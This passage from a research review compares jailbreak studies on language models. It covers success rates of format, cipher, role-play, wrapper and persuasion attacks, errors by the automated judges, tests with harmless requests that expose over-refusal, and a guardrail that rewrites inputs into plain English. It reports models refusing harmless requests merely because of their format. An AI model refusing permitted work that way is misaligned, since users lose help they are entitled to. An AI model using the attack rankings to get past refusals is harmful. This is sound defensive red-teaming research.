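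An attempt counted as a success only if a scoring model flagged the response and at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, then agreed it was harmful. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
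| Six fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Applying six transformations to 7,826 requests gives 46,956 attempts on each model. Only 80 of these worked on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Opus 4.8 did worst on cybersecurity requests, where the success rate was 0.5%.

The gap between 0.17% and 8.52% overstates the advantage of tree search, because one tree-search attempt can use many prompts while a fixed transformation gets one. It is fairer to count the requests that at least one transformation broke. If all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the six transformations together broke 1.0% of requests, which is still far below the rate for tree search. Persuasion, which also gets a single try, worked about 18 times as often as the fixed transformations on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5. Rewriting each request individually therefore seems to help the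 attacker even without extra tries.

Franco does not give separate success rates for the six transformations, but even if every success had come from Base64, its success rate would be 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

The five judges disagreed a lot. Of the 6,840 responses they assessed, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. For tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8's rate was 5.76% under the four-vote rule, but it would be 8.68% if three votes were enough and 1.37% if all five were required. The judges also assessed only responses that the scoring model had flagged, and that model could have missed harmful answers written in a cipher, for example. But even if the true count for fixed transformations were ten times as high, Opus 4.8's rate for them would be only 1.7%.

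Franco concludes from these results that obfuscation alone no longer works as an attack on frontier models, and suggests that safety training has largely fixed these weaknesses. The results support the first claim well for the six transformations and two models tested, but not for formats in general, because none of the six puts a request into JSON, SQL or another data format. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, since a hosted model may have protections other than its training.

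The study also reports no success rate for the plain requests. If the models already refused nearly all of those, the low rates for ciphers and Base64 mean these formats did not get around the refusals. The size of any remaining format effect is unknown.

### When the model returns nothing

Many of the attempts got an empty response, which can never count as harmful. Over tree search and persuasion together, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. Leaving out the empty responses changes the comparison between the models:

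| Attack, non-empty responses only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under tree search, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears. Franco infers that Fable 5 looked safer against this attack mainly because it more often declined to reply. That is plausible, but the two models did not answer the same prompts. If Fable 5 returned nothing to the most obviously harmful prompts, the rest would be harder to recognise as harmful, which would raise the attack success rate on them. The persuasion results are easier to interpret because Fable 5's rate stays far below those of the other two models whether or not empty responses are counted.

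An outsider usually cannot tell whether an empty response came from the model or from a separate filter, as with the refusals in the JSON and SQL experiments. A filter that decodes Base64 before checking a message would stop Base64 attacks even if the model had never learned to refuse them.

The published response rates cover only tree search and persuasion, so we don't know how often the models refused, returned nothing or misread the request under the fixed transformations. Of these outcomes, only a refusal would be evidence that safety training carried over to the new format.

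### What is missing for Fable 5.1

Franco ran no fixed transformations, such as encodings or ciphers, on Fable 5.1, and the PAIR campaign on this model ended because of its cost. The results therefore cover only tree search and persuasion.

Persuasion succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1, out of 7,826 attempts on each. Robustness to a known attack can evidently fall from one release to the next, so a newer model may not resist the fixed transformations as well as Fable 5 did.

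Part of this rise may come from a change in the attacker. The tests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write the attacks, and the later tests on Fable 5.1 used a newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters. Franco argues that a better attacker should raise success rates about equally for all attacks, whereas tree search improved much less than persuasion. But a better attacker might help most when there is only one try, because tree search can make up for a weak first prompt. Nobody has yet run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. Franco is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size.

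### The Resilience Gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open-weight models with and without attacks and reports the difference. Three are relatively small (Gemma 3n E4B, LFM2 24B and Qwen2.5 7B) and five are larger (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). The researchers chose them largely by number of downloads, so the group includes some older models, such as Qwen2.5 from 2024.

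The test set has 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each model received every prompt in its plain form and again under each attack, always as a single message. The benchmark includes twelve attacks, but the results exclude one because of a problem with the automated evaluator.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap,

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\mathrm{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\mathrm{attack}},$$

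where NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of responses that do not break the benchmark's safety standard. A positive gap means that the attacks made the model less safe. Over all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. The gap is therefore 88.92 − 81.35, or 7.57 percentage points.

The baseline of 11.08% reflects how the researchers chose the prompts. They screened about 12,000 candidates on 12 models, kept only those that drew unsafe responses from at least two models, and then favoured prompts that most of the models had answered safely. This makes sense for a test of attacks, because an attack's effect is hard to measure on prompts that models always or never answer safely. But it means that the 11.08% is not a typical failure rate for plain harmful requests and should not be compared with baseline rates from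 other studies.

The three small models account for the whole average gap. Their mean gap was about 21 points, while the mean over all eight models was 7.57, so the mean for the five larger models must have been about half a point below zero. On average, the attacks did not make the larger models less safe than they were on the plain prompts. The difference between the two groups is large, but the researchers call it preliminary because it depends on so few models.

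An earlier version of the benchmark reported an average gap of 19.8 points. The two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and evaluators, so the drop to 7.57 is not evidence of progress.

### Wrappers and schemas

MLCommons sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt. These are the average rates of unsafe responses over the eight models:

| Category | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Plain prompts, no attack | 11.1% |
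| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | between 12.0% and 14.9% |
| Direct orders to override the rules | between 12.0% and 14.9% |
| Small changes to the wording or characters | between 12.0% and 14.9% |

The "wrappers and schemas" category is the most relevant to format attacks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the benchmark's classification. It places wrappers and schemas in the same family as encodings, but separates attacks that change how the text is represented from those that put the request inside a structure. According to Maple, Yucel and colleagues, the successful attacks in the wrappers and schemas category supply a structured container for the output.

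According to *PIAtlas* (2026), a survey that compares several classifications of prompt injection, the MLCommons category with the 32.8% success rate seems to include both requests written in JSON or SQL and wrappers that merely surround a request with other text. One attack listed there supplies the beginning of the model's response, which is closer to the prefilling attack than to a data format. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 32.8% comes from data formats, because MLCommons keeps its choice of attacks secret to prevent developers from training against them.

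Some of the category rates also depend on very few attacks. The results cover eleven attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories contain only one attack each. If wrappers and schemas is one of them, its 32.8% rate describes a single attack and may not apply to others of the same kind. The researchers also tried several versions of each attack on three development models and kept the most successful one, so the rates are higher than they would be for a typical version.

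The average also doesn't show whether wrappers work on the larger models. MLCommons has withheld each model's results by category because its margins of error are still too uncertain. The small models deteriorated much more overall, so they may account for most of the successes with wrappers.

The encodings raised the rate of unsafe responses by only one to four points above the plain prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn that the increase may be small because the models failed to decode the requests rather than refused them, a problem that also appeared in the quad-state evaluation.

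### How far to trust the evaluator

The benchmark's automated evaluator makes many mistakes. It gives each response two scores, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving usable help. For most hazards, a response counts as unsafe if either score is the maximum. The evaluator missed 16.4% of the responses that humans had labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe.

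These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the evaluator flagged 37.9% of safe responses, the measured rate would be at least 37.9% even for a model whose responses were all safe. But the measured rate under attack was 18.65%, and no category in the table exceeded 35.7%. The human-labelled set must be harder to judge than the benchmark itself, perhaps because it contains fewer clear refusals. It has 859 responses to 15 prompts and includes none from two of the attacks that the researchers added later. One person labelled most of the responses.

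The true error rate on the benchmark is thus lower than the published one, but unknown. The evaluator's mistakes can also distort the Resilience Gap because, as the researchers acknowledge, responses to attacked prompts are harder to judge than responses to plain ones. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 12% of safe responses to attacked prompts, a gap of almost seven points would appear with no change in the model's safety.

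Such errors could partly explain the results by hazard. Plain prompts about violent crime drew an unsafe response only 1.56% of the time (3 of 192 responses), compared with 20.31% for those about sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all 11 hazards were between 14.8% and 22.7%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say the rates converged because attacks have the most refusals to bypass where models refuse most reliably. An evaluator that wrongly flagged a similar share of responses to attacks for every hazard would also make the rates converge, and both effects may be present.

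Evaluator error is less likely to explain the whole difference between wrappers (32.8%) and encodings (under 15%), but the evaluator may make more errors on some formats than on others. The order of the categories is therefore more reliable than the rates, though it still needs checking against human labels for each category.

### Three models that seemed safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning that they gave a smaller share of unsafe responses under attack than to plain prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them:

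- The model may not have understood the transformed prompt, so its answer was irrelevant and harmless.
- The model may have given a harmful answer in an encoded or unusual form that the evaluator failed to read.
- The model may have recognised the form of the attack and refused for that reason, whatever the request was. Such a model might also refuse harmless requests in the same form.

Only the last of these involves safety training that responds to the attack, and even then the model may not have recognised the harm in the request.

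A model with a negative gap can still be vulnerable to some attacks, because the gap is an average. For example, suppose a model has a baseline unsafe rate of 11%, and nine attacks lower it to 5% while two others almost triple it to 30%. The average under attack is 9.5%, which gives a gap of −1.5 points. Any of the three models could have such a weakness to wrappers.

### Why the two results look so different

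The studies' results differ less for encodings than for role-play. The Claude figures for both are the upper limits calculated above.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 11.1% |
| Encodings | at most 1.0% | at most 0.2% | 12.0–14.9% |
| Role-play | at most 1.0% | at most 0.2% | 35.7% |
| Data formats and other wrappers | not tested | not tested | 32.8% |

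Encodings worked only slightly better than plain prompts in the MLCommons results and had almost no effect in Franco's. Both results are consistent with the view that an encoding alone is now a weak attack. If the open models often failed to decode the requests, however, the two results have different explanations.

Differences in the attacks tested could explain at most part of the remaining disagreement. Franco did not test data formats, and formats such as SQL had been far more effective than encodings in the 2025 experiments. This would explain the last row. The row above it needs another explanation, because both studies tested role-play, and it succeeded at least 35 times as often in the MLCommons results. Other differences between the studies must therefore matter a great deal, and they could affect the rates for wrappers just as much.

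One difference is the protection around the model. Anthropic controls the whole service through which people use Claude and can add filters to it. MLCommons tested open-weight models hosted on another company's service, where such filters are presumably weaker or missing. The MLCommons researchers expect a system with added guardrails to do better than the model alone.

The judges also used very different standards. Franco counted a response as harmful only if four of five judges agreed, while the MLCommons evaluator tended to flag doubtful cases and counted a response as unsafe if it endorsed harmful behaviour, even without giving practical help. MLCommons could easily count a role-play answer in the voice of an approving character as unsafe when Franco would not.

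The attacks probably also differed in quality. Franco used standard transformations from published work, which developers have had years to train against, including a type of role-play that has circulated since the early days of ChatGPT. MLCommons selected the versions that worked best in its own trials.

So the two studies are compatible. But neither tested requests in data formats on a hosted frontier model, and neither the 32.8% from open models nor the 0.17% from other transformations should be used as an estimate for that case.

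### Combinations on hosted models

A third test comes closer to filling the gap. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), mostly from the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 attack techniques, including encodings, role-play and structured data such as JSON, YAML and XML. They combined these techniques into 1,500 fixed attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They ran the attacks on hosted models in June and July 2026. The requests concerned cyberattacks and weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

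An attack counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas. The table gives the number of universal attacks found.

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The expert also found no universal attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were tested two weeks before the newest models. On Grok 4.5, more than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal. The estimated cost of finding a universal attack by random search was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can therefore infer little about a model's robustness from whether it is hosted.

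A model with a count of zero may still have a serious weakness, because an attack that succeeded on half of the requests would not count as universal. The evaluator also missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample that people had labelled, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. This high threshold makes the results for Grok and Gemini more worrying and those for Claude and GPT less reassuring.

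To limit misuse, the report does not name the techniques that worked best, so it is unclear whether structured data contributed much to the successes on Grok and Gemini. For Claude and GPT, we know only that no combination that included structured data reached the 75% threshold.

The researchers attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, not to safety training alone. Anthropic introduced separate classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered protections to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings and structured data, and monitors that examine a model's reasoning and internal activity. If the leading developers already use such measures, a format attack on their services may fail because a filter or monitor stopped it, so the failure is weak evidence that the model itself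 would refuse requests in that format.

Grok also improved unevenly. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal attacks stayed about the same or rose.

### How much a combination adds

Researchers have to test the parts of a combined attack separately to see why it works. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, published in April 2026, tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The attack combines a table that contrasts good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own answer in JSON. The table and the JSON demand change the layout of the response, but all three elements change the task or the framing.

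| Elements | Categories where the attack worked | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The study used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but its success rates are percentages of categories, not of prompts. The study does not state how many of the ten prompts had to work for a category to count. If one was enough, an attack that worked on about 12% of prompts would be expected to succeed in about 71% of categories. The headline figure of 71.4% could therefore reflect either a very effective attack or a fairly weak one that had ten tries in each category.

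Seven categories are also too few to establish a difference between one element and three. If the full attack also worked in the category where the contrast alone had worked, only four categories changed, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* attributes the result to overload, meaning that several demands at once leave the model too little capacity to keep track of its safety rules. It also presents the result as support for mismatched generalisation. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. There are no results for the persona alone, the self-rating alone or the plain requests, so the self-rating by itself might account for most of the effect. Adding the persona to the other two elements made no difference, contrary to what a simple overload account predicts. A longer but harmless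 extra task would have been a useful control, because it would add load without changing how the model presents its answer.

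## Tests with harmless requests in the same formats

Several results in the previous section had more than one explanation. Three open models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain prompts, for example, and nobody could tell whether they had become more careful or more confused. When a format attack rarely works, there are three likely reasons:

- The model recognises that the request is harmful and refuses it.
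- The model refuses anything in that format, whether or not it is harmful.
- The model cannot read the input, so it has nothing harmful to say.

A failed attack shows that safety training carried over to the format only if it failed because the model recognised the harm. To find out why an attack failed, researchers can send harmless requests in the same format and run a comprehension check, which asks the model only to decode the text. The following results are invented and cover three models with the same attack success rate on a cipher.

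| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Harmless text decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 95% |
| B | 5% | 92% | 95% |
| C | 5% | 6% | 3% |

A benchmark of harmful requests written in a cipher would rank three models equally if model A recognises the harm, model B refuses every request in the cipher, and model C cannot read it. But model B is useless to anyone with a legitimate reason to use the cipher, and model C's successors are likely to be less safe as they learn to read it.

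Both checks are needed because a model may refuse a text that it cannot read. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral 7B refused every request in mathematical bold letters, harmful or harmless, as model B does, but it decoded none of the text in the comprehension check. Real models can also combine the three reasons, refusing some requests in a format and misreading others.

### Harmless requests split over images

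An earlier section covers Broomfield and colleagues' paired tests of text and images. As controls, they also wrote 90 harmless everyday requests, such as drafting a thank-you letter after a job interview, and put each into two of their attack formats. One format splits the key phrase across several coloured images, and the other is the cipher that uses the images' colours as its key. The table compares the results with those for harmful requests in the same formats.

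| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.00% | 69.44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.00% | 64.44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.50% | 23.33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.50% | 47.22% |
| GPT-4o | 44.00% | 12.78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.50% | 23.89% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest attack success rate, but it also refused more than two-thirds of the harmless requests, which means much of its apparent safety came from rejecting the format. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same attack success rate, but GPT-4o mini refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. The topic can't explain these refusals, because a request for a thank-you letter isn't sensitive.

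Some of the 69.44% may come from misreading the requests. The scoring model gives a zero both to a refusal and to a response that fails to decode the request. In one example from the study, the hidden request was for help with a programming interface, and the tested model declined to assist with a "harmful" activity. It had evidently treated the request as harmful without working out what it was.

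The two columns are not perfectly comparable either, because harmful requests got three attempts, any of which could count as a success, while harmless requests got one. The averages also combine formats with very different results. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 25% of the time with split images and 1% with the colour cipher, while the rates for GPT-4o mini were 4% and 46%. Broomfield and colleagues do not report refusals of harmless requests by format, so we can't tell whether Claude mostly refused even harmless requests in the cipher.

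They had no access to the models' safety data, but they suggest that over-refusal is worst for formats that are common in that data and rare in other training data. If ciphers appear in training mostly alongside refusals, a model could learn to treat any cipher as a sign of harm. This is the reverse of the SafeStyle result, where harmless training data in a certain style weakened refusals in that style.

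Text in an image is not enough to cause these refusals. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe 1,200 images of harmless written instructions. Seventeen of the models refused less than 2% of the time, and the other, Llama 4 Scout, refused 12.7% of the time. The task was much easier than Broomfield and colleagues', because each instruction was in one piece and the model did not have to carry it out. Most of the models were also newer. The difference in results suggests, but doesn't prove, that having to assemble a hidden instruction triggers refusals.

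Ren and colleagues also used images of harmful instructions. GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of these, compared with 0.6% of the harmless ones, so its refusals must have depended on the text's meaning. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful images. That is not necessarily worse, because describing an image of a harmful instruction is very different from following the instruction. Refusing harmful inputs more often than harmless ones is only desirable when the harmful ones should be refused.

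### Instructions the models could not read

Broomfield and colleagues' results for Welsh and Tamil show that a model can look safe because it misreads the text of an attack. Attacks that put English text in images succeeded 22.35% of the time, compared with 8.58% for Welsh or Tamil text. Judged by these rates alone, image attacks seem less dangerous when the text is in a rare language.

A simpler explanation for the low attack success rate is that the models could rarely understand the instructions in the images. On average, six models understood 44.82% of Welsh and Tamil instructions given as text but only 2.83% of those given in images. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash understood none of the Welsh images, although Gemini had understood most of the instructions in Welsh text. That rate is therefore very little evidence about how these models would treat harmful requests that they could read.

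This comprehension check is imprecise, partly because a short refusal may not show whether the model understood the request. But a fall from 45% to 3% is too large for short refusals alone to explain, especially since they also affected the check on the text versions. Asking a model to decode harmless text avoids this problem, as long as the model agrees to do it.

### Is it the encoding or the announcement?

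Zhang and colleagues used harmless requests on the same themes as the harmful ones, which makes for a harder test than thank-you letters. A model that reacts to a topic will refuse both kinds. They call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap:

$$\Delta = r_{\mathrm{harmful}} - r_{\mathrm{harmless}}.$$

A model that refuses 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a harm gap of 82 points. A model that refuses all requests, or none, has a gap of zero.

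An encoded request usually comes with a notice that the text is encoded. Zhang and colleagues also put this notice in front of ordinary text, to separate its effect from that of the encoding. The table gives refusal rates for 100 requests of each kind, with the look-alike characters described earlier as the encoding.

| Model | Harmless: plain | Harmless: announcement only | Harmless: announcement and encoding | Harmful: announcement and encoding |
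|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | 91% |

Qwen2.5 7B still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, unlike Llama 3.1 8B. A typical study of attacks would not show this difference, because it would report only the last column, where the four models look similar.

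Most of Llama's refusals of harmless requests appeared when an introductory sentence announced that the text was encoded, even though the text was still plain. An experimenter who compared only plain and encoded requests would have wrongly attributed the effect mainly to the changed characters. On Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the effect came from the changed characters. However, the announcement is false when the text is plain, so a model might refuse partly because the input makes no sense. A true but equally unusual introduction would be a useful extra control.

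The refusal rates include some responses that are not refusals in the usual sense, because the judge had instructions to count a response as a refusal if it was irrelevant or only repeated the request. For look-alike characters, Llama repeated the text in 11 of its 100 responses to one set of requests and in 26 to the other. The harm gap is still almost exactly zero without these responses, but repeating a text is closer to failing at the task than to declining it, so "refuses everything" is a little too strong.

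Harmless requests can also show that a judge is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues used a second judge to decide whether each response was a successful jailbreak. It reported success on 61–70% of plain harmless requests, which contain no attack. The judge was mostly detecting whether the model had answered, so Zhang and colleagues reported no attack success rates.

### What preference training did to the harm gap

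The checkpoints from Tülu 3's training are public, so Zhang and colleagues could repeat the test after each stage. The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Checkpoint | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 100% | 45% | 99% | 79% |
| After DPO | 96% | 17% | 90% | 61% |
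| Final | 96% | 16% | 94% | 48% |

The harm gap rose by 25 points for plain requests and 26 for encoded ones between the first and last checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved both conditions about equally and left the difference between them unchanged. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, so someone who looked only at those requests might have decided that the model had become slightly less safe.

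The intermediate checkpoint complicates this conclusion. DPO raised the plain gap by 24 points but the encoded gap by only 9, which could be chance with 100 requests of each kind. Most of the increase in the encoded gap came in the final stage, which does not train on preferences. So in this model, preference training mainly improved judgement about plain requests, and the improvement carried over to encoded requests only partly, if at all. These results come from one model and one encoding. The two other encodings in the experiment produced too many repeated texts for reliable results.

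Tests with harmless requests in the same formats are rare. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, and only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), measured how often models refuse harmless requests in its own encodings. They also checked two standard benchmarks of over-refusal, which use only plain text. According to Zhang and colleagues, Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests to be safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary, then encoded them with five ciphers. The highest refusal rate was 40%, on GPT-OSS-20B. Wei and colleagues had used a harmless control in 2023, but it was a single prompt. The eleven papers come from a collection that Zhang and colleagues assembled, so other papers may have run such tests too.

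### Do disguised requests get worse answers?

One argument is that an unusual format partly limits the harm an attack can do. A model that complies with a request in a cipher has to decode the request and perhaps encode its answer, which might leave it with too little capacity to answer well. In that case, format attacks would do less harm than their success rates suggest.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic on the company's own models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions on five science benchmarks, most of them about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the model to reason and kept the best result. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline, and measured the relative loss,

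$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}.$$

On the disguised questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 still scored higher on the disguised questions than Sonnet 4.5 did on the plain ones.

These averages may understate the difference between weak and strong models, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the loss recalculated after subtracting 25 points from both accuracies.

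| Model | Plain | Disguised (average) | Relative loss | Loss above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 64% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% | 36% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% | 8% |

By this measure, Haiku 4.5 lost almost two-thirds of its real ability on these questions when they were disguised, and Opus 4.6 lost very little. The argument that disguised formats limit misuse because they also make models less able to answer therefore holds for weaker models, but mostly not for the strongest one.

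Much of the loss seems to come from failed decoding. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three models and found that decoding the question correlated strongly with answering it correctly (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 failed to decode, as Wei and colleagues' account predicts.

Even strong models still lost some performance. The loss was larger on tasks that need more reasoning, though Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on questions about DNA cloning. In a preliminary experiment on longer research tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average under nine of the jailbreaks. The model used tools and was told to keep working in the disguised form, but it often reverted to plain text, so the 40% figure is uncertain.

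The design could overstate or understate the loss of ability. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so some of the measured loss may be caution rather than lost ability. But several formats gave the answer options in plain text after the disguised question, and a knowledgeable model can sometimes pick the right option without reading the question. All five models are from one company, and the questions are substitutes for harmful ones. The study also measures retained ability separately from whether an attack succeeds, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters.

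### Rewriting the input in plain English

If a model can read a format but fails to refuse harmful requests in it, one remedy is to translate each request into a form where refusals work. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail, a protective layer around a model, that does this with GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o receives the input, including any images, and restates it as an instruction in plain English without answering it.
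2. GPT-4o responds to the restated request.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise the system discards the response and sends the original input to GPT-4o, and the user receives the answer to that.

NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit from Nvidia that uses a language model to check whether a message breaks a written policy. The guardrail test used the two image formats that had worked best against GPT-4o, with the harmless requests as a control. The third row of the table shows the results when the system uses only the response to the restated request.

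| System | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 6% | 17% |
| Restated request only | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |

NeMo stopped about as many attacks as rewriting but refused more than twice as many harmless requests. Its policy forbids code and garbled language, so it is partly designed to block formats. Testing such a system only on harmful requests can make it look better than it is. In a test on text ciphers, when the cipher was spread over several turns, NeMo with GPT-4 let no attacks through but also blocked 96.1% of completely harmless requests in the same cipher. A simpler judge that Broomfield and colleagues built on GPT-4 also let no attacks through, and it blocked only 2.1% of the completely harmless requests but 35.7% of harmless requests that contained toxic words.

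The rewriting results are good evidence that GPT-4o already had most of what it needed to refuse. The same model rewrote the request and responded to it, without extra safety training. It could evidently decode the images, and it usually refused once the request was in plain English. So most of the successful attacks worked because its refusals did not extend to the format. This agrees with Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, though the guardrail experiment did not measure the model's internal representations.

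A second chance to refuse cannot explain most of the improvement, though it would lower attack success even without rewriting. Responding only to the restated request, with no second check, cut attack success from 44% to 14%. With both checks, attack success was 6%, as expected if they failed independently (0.14 × 0.44 ≈ 0.06). A better alternative explanation is that the restated request may describe the harm more openly than the original, because the rewriting instructions ask for the core intent.

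Refusals of harmless requests rose by four points, or about eight of the 180 prompts. The true increase could be somewhat larger or smaller, but it can't be negative on average, because the guardrail only adds refusals. Most of the 17% refusal rate comes from GPT-4o's own refusals of requests in the original format. A system that gave users the answer to the restated request would refuse only 6% of harmless requests, but it would let through more than twice as many attacks. Broomfield and colleagues checked that 6% by hand and found that most were errors by the scoring model.

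Rewriting can fail in several ways:

- **The rewriter misreads the input.** A garbled restatement gives the model nothing to refuse, so the original goes through. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the model it protects. A cheaper rewriter would leave a gap in exactly the formats that only the stronger model can read.
- **The restatement loses the harm.** A summary can leave out the detail that made a request dangerous, while the model still receives that detail in the original.
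- **The model would answer the plain version.** Rewriting cannot add refusals that the model lacks in plain English. Each restatement is also in effect a paraphrase, and some of Addepalli and colleagues' paraphrases got past GPT-4o's refusals.
- **The attacker targets the rewriter.** The rewriter is a language model that reads text from the attacker, who could try to make it produce a harmless restatement. Broomfield and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and adaptive ones often succeed where fixed ones fail, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

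The guardrail also makes ordinary use slower and more expensive, because every request that passes the check needs three responses instead of one. Its published results cover one model and two image formats, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works with JSON, SQL or text ciphers.
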